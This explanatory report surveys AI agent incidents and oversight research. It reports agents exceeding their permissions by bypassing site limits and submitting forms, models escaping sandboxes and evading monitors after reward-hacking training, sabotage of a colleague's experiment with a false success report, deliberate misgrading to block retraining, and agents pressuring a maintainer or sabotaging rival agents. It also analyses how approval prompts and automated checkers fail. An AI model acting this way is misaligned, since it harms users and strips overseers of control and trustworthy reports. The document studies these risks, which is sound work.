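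The agent was working on live pages, and nothing prevented it from submitting the form. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, about two months after the agent sent the tip. On 7 October, according to CBS News, the company told the police, who had not known. That was 81 days after the agent sent the tip. Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

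*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's test models sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Someone checking what the agents submitted could have caught the May application and prevented the other 19.

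Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. This description fits the paid data and the page-fetching tool well, and the behaviour resembles a mild form of the recklessness in the break-ins. It does not explain the police tip well, because nothing was blocking the agent. The agent's instructions for the exercise were to carry out tasks on whatever page came up, and it did not make an exception for a murder inquiry. That looks like poor judgement by both the agent and the people who designed the exercise.

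### A model trained on tasks it could cheat

If persistence comes from training, changing the training should change how far a model will go. Anthropic tested this in an experiment it published on 31 August. During training, developers score a model in practice environments, but some of these are faulty and give high scores for work the model has not done. Exploiting such a fault is called reward hacking.

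Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 environments in which it was possible to cheat. All 80 came from the company's actual collection of training environments. Models had cheated in some of them during earlier training runs, and reviewers had found that the rest could be exploited too. The researchers then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on real incidents from that summer. Another language model made up the results of every tool call, so nothing real was at risk.

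Besides cheating on exercises, the model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and to outsiders. It tampered with the function that calculated its reward, gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Researchers ran the same security simulations on the model before its extra training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

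The comparison with the model's earlier version is the most valuable part, because the two differ only in the added training. It is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to take long series of harmful actions to complete a task, including actions nobody rewarded directly.

It is less clear how far this explains the real incidents. Anthropic's ordinary training also included faulty environments. During a month-long freeze in April, the company flagged over 10% of those in use, for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. But researchers had picked all 80 of the experimental model's environments for their faults.

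The September investigation also found biased reasoning in training runs. If the environments had been rewarding this habit, it should have become more common as training went on, but it did not. Narrow pursuit of task success is therefore a well-supported explanation for recklessness but a weaker one for biased reasoning, for which Anthropic found no single root cause. The company does not consider cheating in training the sole cause of the incidents.

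### Staged scenarios and a motive of the model's own

Anthropic did not find a model pursuing a goal beyond its assigned task in any of the break-ins. The evidence for such goals comes mostly from staged scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six developers in fictional workplaces. One AI model played the people and systems around the agent, and another classified the agent's actions from each finished transcript. The researchers ran each model 20 times for the workplace scenarios.

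In one scenario, an agent at an AI company worked on an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own states. The agent had objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. For example, it altered the experiment so it would appear to succeed, then reported that all had gone well. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Models interfered openly far more often. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs but told the team.

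In a second scenario, the agent worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing a company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. When asked to tidy the accounts, DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. The agents that altered records did harm, but they did what their user wanted. In other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop acting. That is a clearer example of an agent pursuing its own goal, even if many people would sympathise with it.

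The best evidence for a motive comes from a simpler experiment. Models often grade other models' work, and developers may use the grades in training. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether Claude had complied, so the right answer was always no. They varied only the prompt's description of what would happen to the grades.

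When Claude Mythos Preview was told that a "non-compliant" grade would be used to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the consequence was reversed, so that a "compliant" grade would count against the behaviour, it did so in 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have made the difference. Neither misunderstanding nor a drive to succeed at the task, which was to grade accurately, can easily explain this.

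Clearer instructions helped a great deal. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong grades fell to 6.7%, largely because it declined to give a valid grade. But when the researchers kept the looser definition and added an explicit option to decline, the Claude models still gave the wrong grade in 4.4% to 26.7% of attempts. The motive probably came from training too, since developers teach models to value such refusals, but it counts as the model's own because it works against the task its principal set.

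These rates are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way at work. The researchers searched for situations that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models, so a model with a low rate may not have been tested on a scenario that would make it fail. For the grading tests, they chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, which may be why the other developers' models gave the wrong grade in at most 14.4% of attempts. Agents may also act differently when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced that suspicion in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs, although it acted secretly about as often in the runs where it didn't.

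Lynch and colleagues cite one incident from real use. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, rejected code that an autonomous agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to force the volunteer to change their mind. If so, the agent may still have been pursuing its original task of getting the code accepted, but by means that no one had approved.

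### How common is it?

The most careful public list of such behaviour is METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contained 44 cases in June 2026. In each case, an agent took steps that were clearly against its user's intention. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen cases come from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the cases from public documents occurred during real use.

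METR scores each case on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope it was given, and *deception* is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers staying within the task's bounds, and the highest covers resisting an active investigation or shutdown attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier, even though seven of the cases are its own.

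Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of the incidents "if applied". The break-ins show why that condition matters, because nobody read the transcripts of those runs for months, even though they recorded everything.

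We can't tell from the list how common such behaviour is, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out while producing those 44 cases. The list is also incomplete. METR found more than 100 cheated solutions in its own tests but included only those it considered most interesting.

Even when the total number of runs is known, the rate of unrequested actions depends heavily on which runs are counted. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July contained an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, when the UK AI Security Institute tested it with internet access deliberately switched on. The two figures cover different models and different kinds of action. The larger pool may also include many runs in which the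 agent had little opportunity to do harm. A rate useful to a company would count only tasks like its own, with the same tools and permissions, but no public list provides one.

Lists of incidents also depend on who looks and who publishes. Of METR's 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's. These counts reflect what the two companies disclose, and a developer that publishes nothing has no public cases. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or withheld much more severe incidents. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). Many may be trivial, but outsiders have no way to tell.

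Most organisations that use agents are less able than an AI laboratory to notice an incident. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts, and it still took months to find an intrusion by its own model. In October, the White House told AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its statement included no consequences for companies that failed to do so.

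## Can a person who approves each action keep control?

To prevent unwanted actions such as deleting a database, many agents use an approval prompt, a request for a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. The prompt is a form of control because the agent can't take the action until the person answers. But it works only if the person notices the requests that should be refused, and for more than forty years research on automation has given reasons to doubt that they will.

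In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the argument, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses the skill and the knowledge of the situation needed to step in. Automation takes over the routine cases that gave the operator practice and leaves the rare, difficult ones. A purchasing manager who has left supplier emails to an agent for a year may still have to judge an unusual contract clause after months without reading a supplier's contract.

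### How attention and skill fail

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. An approval prompt encourages this bias because people agree more readily with a decision if they see it before forming their own view. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many routine prompts, can set in within a single working session.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means. People lose it when they watch a process instead of carrying it out. If the delivery agent asks whether it may write to the supplier's sales director, a manager who hasn't followed the work won't know that the usual contact is away or what the agent has already promised. Deskilling, the loss of ability through lack of practice, happens more slowly, and a break can't reverse it the way it can restore attention.

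Even an alert and skilled person can approve a harmful action if the prompt leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

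*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that judging an action may require information that the action itself doesn't contain. Suppose the delivery agent asks to open the factory's confidential price list, which is reasonable when comparing freight offers. Twenty prompts later, it asks to attach a file called "summary" to an email to the supplier. Each request looks harmless, but together they may reveal the prices.

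### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

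The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a second AI model checks actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Part of that fall could be because the testers who clicked fastest also reached the most prompts.

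Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Auto mode therefore let through 116 commands, and testers caught only about 5% of those. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default for most of its plans. The testers were also paid to complete exercises on a stranger's code, and a developer whose own customer records were at stake would probably look harder at a deletion command. The testers may therefore have caught fewer dangerous commands than developers would in real work. Still, developers would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the automated check.

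The check may also catch a somewhat smaller share of dangerous commands in real work than the 89% it caught in the experiment, because the experiment's commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real actions in which agents had gone beyond what the company's staff wanted. The check missed 17% of these, compared with 11% in the experiment.

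### Ten dangerous commands in 10,000 prompts

If 10 of every 10,000 commands an agent proposes are dangerous, human reviewers would miss about nine of them at the testers' average rate. The automated check would miss about one, or nearly two if its miss rate is 17%.

The automated check also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's earlier test, which would be about 40 of the 10,000 here. At that rate, most blocks would be false alarms, but they would cause little disruption, because each refusal comes with an instruction to look for a safer route and the agent usually carries on.

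One missed command in 10,000 still matters, partly because agents work so fast. The twenty agents in the earlier review-load calculation together make 6,000 tool calls an hour. If every call needed checking and one in a thousand was dangerous, the automated check would miss a dangerous one about every hour and a half.

Removing the prompts also lets agents do more. According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The check lets through roughly an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did. If a company responded by running eight times as many commands, about as many dangerous ones would get through as before.

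In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Many users give vague instructions like this, so the same mistake can recur at every company that relies on the check. The number of misses is also a poor measure of the damage, because a single command can be enough to lose a live database, as happened at PocketOS.

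### What users do with the prompts

Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in real use. This rate alone does not prove that they are careless. If only 10 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse only those 10 and approve 99.9%.

When Claude presents a plan for a task, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times the rate for single actions. Users evidently read plans and have opinions about them. But they may reject a plan because another design is better, so the high rejection rate does not show that they spot dangers in plans.

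Sixty-two percent of users have at some point used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission checks.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied software practitioners through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee called careful approval "exhausting", and another said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

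In the survey, 76.6% of these practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. That is a sensible rule, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the testers' 13.6%. The survey respondents were different people, recruited through professional contacts and social media, and they may be more careful than the testers. People also tend to overestimate their own diligence.

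Anthropic reports that, among real user sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. One engineer quoted by Vorwerck goes back to checking each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions more often involve work that could cause serious harm.

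### When people catch more

People did much better in an independent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people recruited from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action themselves blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones.

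| | Anthropic | Yan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Professional testers | People from outside the software industry |
| Requests to catch | One per session | Seven of 18 |
| Form of the request | A computer command | A plain-language description |
| What was wrong with it | Clearly dangerous | Outside the assigned task |
| Share that people stopped | 13.6% | 59.6% |

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but several seem to have made the task easier for Yan's participants. They had few prompts to read, could understand them, and met a doubtful one at least every few minutes. A developer may approve hundreds of harmless commands before a bad one appears.

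Some of the approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Among participants who had to approve each action themselves, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not requested but many people would welcome. Only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

A second group had help from an AI model, which allowed eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven actions that went beyond the task. Participants approved 46% of those seven. The group blocked no more than the people who had judged all 18 actions unaided, even though they had fewer prompts and spent about 12 seconds on each instead of 8.

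A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, and overall the group blocked only about 40% of such actions. A "never" rule for reading private data would have blocked two unnecessary actions and no useful ones, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence of protection.

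Yan's second group and Anthropic's auto mode both used a model to flag risky actions. In Yan's study, a person reviewed the flagged actions and often approved them anyway. Auto mode instead blocks the action and leaves the agent to find another way. A good check therefore protects more when it blocks flagged actions by default than when it leaves the decision to a person inclined to approve them.

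Asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this effect in a model of a reviewer who tires with each request. The result doesn't come from observing human reviewers, but the testers' decline from 17% to 5% fits it.

At those rates, using software to choose which commands a person reviews would help, but most of the dangerous ones would still get through. Suppose the software picks 50 commands out of the 10,000, including nine of the ten dangerous ones. A fresh reviewer who refuses 17% would stop one or two of the nine. A tired reviewer who went through all 10,000 and refused 5% would probably stop at most one of the ten.

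### How experienced users supervise

Perhaps people who use agents every day have a better way to supervise them than answering approval prompts. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

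Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the change, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, but over 90% of turns still ran without an interruption.

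The number of interruptions does not measure how often users caught dangers. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. In agents that other companies built with Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones.

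The agent can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This reduces the burden on the person, but it works only when the model recognises that it is unsure, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did not ask.

Interviews give a closer view of the work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, spoke to 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four kinds of oversight work:

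- *Setting limits beforehand*, for example with a list of things the agent must never delete.
- *Planning with the agent*, which includes splitting a large task into small parts that are easy to test.
- *Watching the agent work* and stopping it if it goes astray.
- *Reviewing the result* and having faults corrected.

They watched their agents very little. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs such as an unusually long run. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of experienced users as active monitors. These developers may have watched less because they gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly. Habits may also have changed within the year, since 69.2% of respondents in the 2026 survey by Salerno and colleagues said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents mid-task.

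The developers talked most about reviewing the result, and they had found shortcuts for doing so. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. They skimmed the agent's summaries and changes for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit".

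Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Code that somebody else wrote is slow to read, and developers must reread it each time the agent makes a correction. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. But the shortcuts leave predictable gaps. An agent can depart from its plan, tests cover only what someone thought to test, and developers who trust the agent most in unfamiliar areas are relying on it where mistakes are hardest to spot.

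### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A stream of approval prompts tires people and encourages quick, habitual answers. Over months, people who hand over the work also get less practice at it, so they become worse at judging whether the agent did it well. Developers may also train models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will further weaken the next round of review.

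The evidence for these steps varies. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports the claim about fatigue. The evidence for deskilling comes largely from developers' own accounts and from research on other uses of AI, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence makes it plausible that people who supervise agents would lose skill, but it does not measure how large or lasting the loss would be. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk that follows from how developers use feedback, but do not show it occurring in an agent.

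Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not learn how far to trust agents the way they did with search engines. They say a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change.

Proposed remedies address both fatigue and loss of skill. Deliberate friction makes reviewers think before approving. They could have to write down a decision before seeing the agent's, choose among several options, or answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" Rotation, breaks and shifts limit the time anyone spends approving. To preserve skill, people would regularly do the underlying task without AI. Employers would also stop rewarding reviewers for volume, and would not let anyone approve an action they benefit from.

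These ideas draw on research into other kinds of automation, and they still need testing on people who supervise agents over long periods. They also take time, which companies hope to save by using agents. Even 30 seconds per action adds up quickly, as the earlier review-load calculation shows, so friction is practical only if something else has already reduced the prompts to a few. Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this, since they recommend automating checks that need no judgement and reviewing finished batches of work instead of each step.

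### From single actions to plans and exceptions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that major agent platforms have independently gone beyond a choice between "approve" and "reject". People can review a plan before the agent starts, change a proposed action, or redirect the agent partway through, and some systems flag irreversible actions. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, separates simple confirmation from a "return of control", which lets the person alter the details. A purchasing manager could then lower a freight offer from $600 to $450 instead of having to accept or refuse it.

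Plans are useful to review because they are short, they arrive before anything has happened, and people actually engage with them. But Dhanorkar and colleagues observed people taking a shortcut, relying on the approved plan instead of checking what the agent did. Approving a plan limits the agent only if something then compares its actions with the plan and stops the ones that depart from it. Some departures will be useful, though, because plans can't anticipate everything. For example, no plan for the late delivery would have mentioned the account handler's absence.

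Users have to decide which actions are exceptions that still need a person. The customers in Vorwerck's account, which is marketing material for auto mode, make similar choices. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro personally checks reviews of colleagues' code before Claude sends them. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set the automated check not to approve messages to other people. Like the engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand, they reserve human attention for actions that affect others or could do lasting damage.

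Once software approves almost everything, people may stop watching. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user, who may not have looked at the session for hours, then has to make decisions just when the agent is repeatedly trying things it should not do. This is an example of Bainbridge's irony, in which an automated system handles the easy part and leaves the hard part to someone who has lost track of the situation.

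The checker is also an AI model, and in Claude Code it comes from the same developer as the agent, so the two may miss the same problems. To keep the agent from persuading the checker to approve an action, Anthropic gives the checker only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the agent's explanations. As a result, the checker sometimes can't tell where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

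Supporters of automated review can argue that it removes little real oversight, since the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. That is a good reason not to rely on approval prompts in long coding sessions, but people are still needed elsewhere. Someone has to read a sample of the actions the check allowed to find any dangerous ones it missed. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. To follow that advice, the organisation needs people who still know those systems well enough to judge a change, and the practice that Mitchell and colleagues recommend is meant to preserve that knowledge.

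Anthropic also argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits if agents run with fewer stops, but the evidence supports its argument for a developer facing hundreds of commands a day. The argument is weaker for an assistant that takes a few actions that are easy to understand. A purchasing manager whose agent sends four emails a day can read them all before they go out. In Yan's experiment, approving each action blocked more overreach than either alternative, though it still let through about 40%.

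## Why do agents that share work get in each other's way?

A company can split a large job among several agents to finish it sooner or because one agent can't take in all the material. A multi-agent system is a set of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone meant them to interact. The factory in the delivery example would have one if its purchasing department used an agent to buy parts and its production department used another to schedule the machines, even if neither department knew about the other's agent.

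Agents that share work have to do four things to coordinate. They have to divide the work so that two of them don't order the same parts. They have to share what they know, so that the scheduling agent learns that only half the shipment is coming. They need a way to settle conflicting instructions, such as "spend less on freight" from one department and "never let the line stop" from another. They also have to decide whether to believe another agent's report when they can't check it. A single agent avoids much of this because its instructions and everything it has learned are in one record.

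### Six ways a team of agents can fail

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes six ways agents can fail together even when one organisation controls them all. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues wrote the report for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, with support from the Australian government. Most of the examples below are shortened from theirs.

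- *Cascading reliability failure.* A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K, and other agents buy materials, rearrange the factory and book trucks for ten times the real demand.
- *Communication failure.* One agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger, and another tells the public that the power is back to normal.
- *Monoculture collapse.* Five fraud-detection agents built on the same model all miss the same new scheme.
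- *Conformity bias.* One agent on a marketing panel argues for a social media campaign, and the others drop their own ideas and agree.
- *Deficient theory of mind*, which means failing to allow for what other agents know or are about to do. One agent orders a large stock of games consoles to meet a surge in demand, while another raises the price by 250% and ends the surge.
- *Mixed motives.* Agents acting for different business units reach a compromise on a shared deadline that overloads one of the units.

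Monoculture collapse and conformity bias can look the same from outside, since both end with every agent agreeing on a wrong answer, but they need different remedies. Having the agents vote before they see one another's answers reduces conformity but does not correct a blind spot they all had from the start.

These examples are invented, and the report does not estimate how often each failure happens. Its main practical point is that testing each agent separately will not reveal these failures. The forecasting agent's misreading would be a small mistake if a person read the forecast. But it becomes expensive because three other agents act on it without checking whether demand could have grown tenfold.

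### Dividing the work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports experiments on several of these problems. The easiest work to divide was a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, because an agent that misses a flaw does not spoil another agent's search.

Researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine (a simulated computer) each. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone, each on an assigned section of code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the collaborating agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The agents working alone found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

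The team therefore found nearly 13 times as many flaws, but it also used about four times as many tokens. Per million tokens, it found 9.9 flaws and the separate agents found 3.2. This comparison still favors the team, because the separate agents had to stay within the core code of each project while the team could search anywhere, and roughly half of the team's finds were outside the core. Counting only flaws in the core code, the team found about 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. To measure the value of coordination alone, researchers would need to compare the team with separate agents that were equally free to choose where to look.

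The two methods found largely different flaws, so a company that wants to find as many as possible has a reason to use both. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found. The agents in the team also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to give teams the advantage in future.

Building software is harder to divide than searching it, because each part has to work with the others. In another experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to create a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. The researchers tried five models and three sets of instructions. The first set only told the agents to form teams, while the second told them which teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest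 to take assignments from it.

The instructions made little difference, and the games were all bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. But the models differed sharply in how they worked together. The researchers measured what fraction of pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into the project's main version, the teams merged, and how much the typical agent worked on files that contained other agents' code.

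| Model | Merged its changes? | Shared files? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Rarely in large teams; with 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 requests and closed few | Agents changed the same files, and their changes often clashed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Mostly | Hardly; each agent kept to its own files |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Mostly | Yes |

Despite their high merge rates, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had mostly learned to stay out of one another's way rather than to collaborate. This is not necessarily a fault, since human programmers also split a program into parts with separate owners so that they rarely edit the same lines. But somebody still has to make the parts fit together, and a high merge rate does not show that anyone did. Sonnet 5's team shared more and still produced a poor game. Anthropic attributes the poor quality partly to the models' taste,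 so it is unclear how much the result would have improved with better coordination.

Agents may also have to share a resource they cannot split into files, such as machine time. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500.

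An agent has reason to ask more often when the others are patient. But agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so here they all began asking more often at once. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on a protocol, but says its success would depend on their instructions and on how inclined the model is to cooperate. A technical cap on how often each agent may ask would prevent the flood of requests without the agents having to agree.

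### A fact that only one agent has

Dividing the work usually divides the information too. Suppose four agents are choosing between two suppliers. All four know that the first supplier is cheaper and closer, but only one knows that it is about to go bankrupt. If the agents discuss only what they all know, they will choose the wrong supplier.

Anthropic ran a version of what psychologists call a hidden-profile task, in which groups of four agents chose between two options in areas such as hiring, investment and buying property. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the worse option, while facts held by individual agents should have been enough to reveal the better one. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Over 400 rounds per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models.

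When the researchers gave all the facts to one agent and let it decide alone, it was right nearly every time, whichever model it used. The agents could therefore reason well enough to make the choice, and the groups failed because the facts did not reach the other agents or did not persuade them. Human groups fail at this task in similar ways. People may never mention what only they know, or may mention it but give up once the others seem to agree with each other.

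*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar failure in a forecasting exercise. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, those with a correct minority view gave it up under pressure to agree. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Each is a single case study, so neither shows how common the problem is.

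Listening more to a lone dissenter would help in these cases, but it would be dangerous if the dissenter were lying. Anthropic tested this risk with an agent that had to make 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. The agent relied on reports from four scripted "scouts", whose observations partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that any source might be unreliable, so it could catch the liar only by noticing that the scout's reports contradicted the others.

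In the routing version, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally did better. The baselines were two simple rules, one to believe every report and the other to ignore the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical across the board would help with the lying scout but hurt with the hidden fact, and that making them more trusting would do the reverse. But an agent can tell the two situations apart. Two other scouts had seen the same road as the liar and contradicted its report, whereas nobody contradicted the agent with the hidden fact because nobody else had looked. An agent can do well at both tasks if it asks whether others were in a position to know, instead of counting how many agree. Mythos 5 did best on both, which suggests that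 this is possible.

Institutions also help people decide how much to trust each other. A court, for example, gives less weight to a witness with something to gain but can still act on one person's testimony. Agents have no equivalent yet, so each has to decide for itself how much to trust the others.

### Three agents, one codebase

The agents in the experiments so far either had a common goal or competed only for a place in a queue. Anthropic's most serious results came from agents whose instructions could not all be carried out. Researchers ran three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each one to rewrite the same Python backend (the part of a web service that runs on a server) in a different programming language. In one example, the languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript. At the start, none of the agents knew that the others existed.

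Each instruction was an ordinary engineering task, but the finished backend could not be in three languages. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the rival versions, protected their own and in some cases disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

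- *Force*: one agent locked the others out of the shared machine.
- *Withdrawal*: all but one agent gave up and refused to take the fight further.
- *Truce*: all three agreed to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
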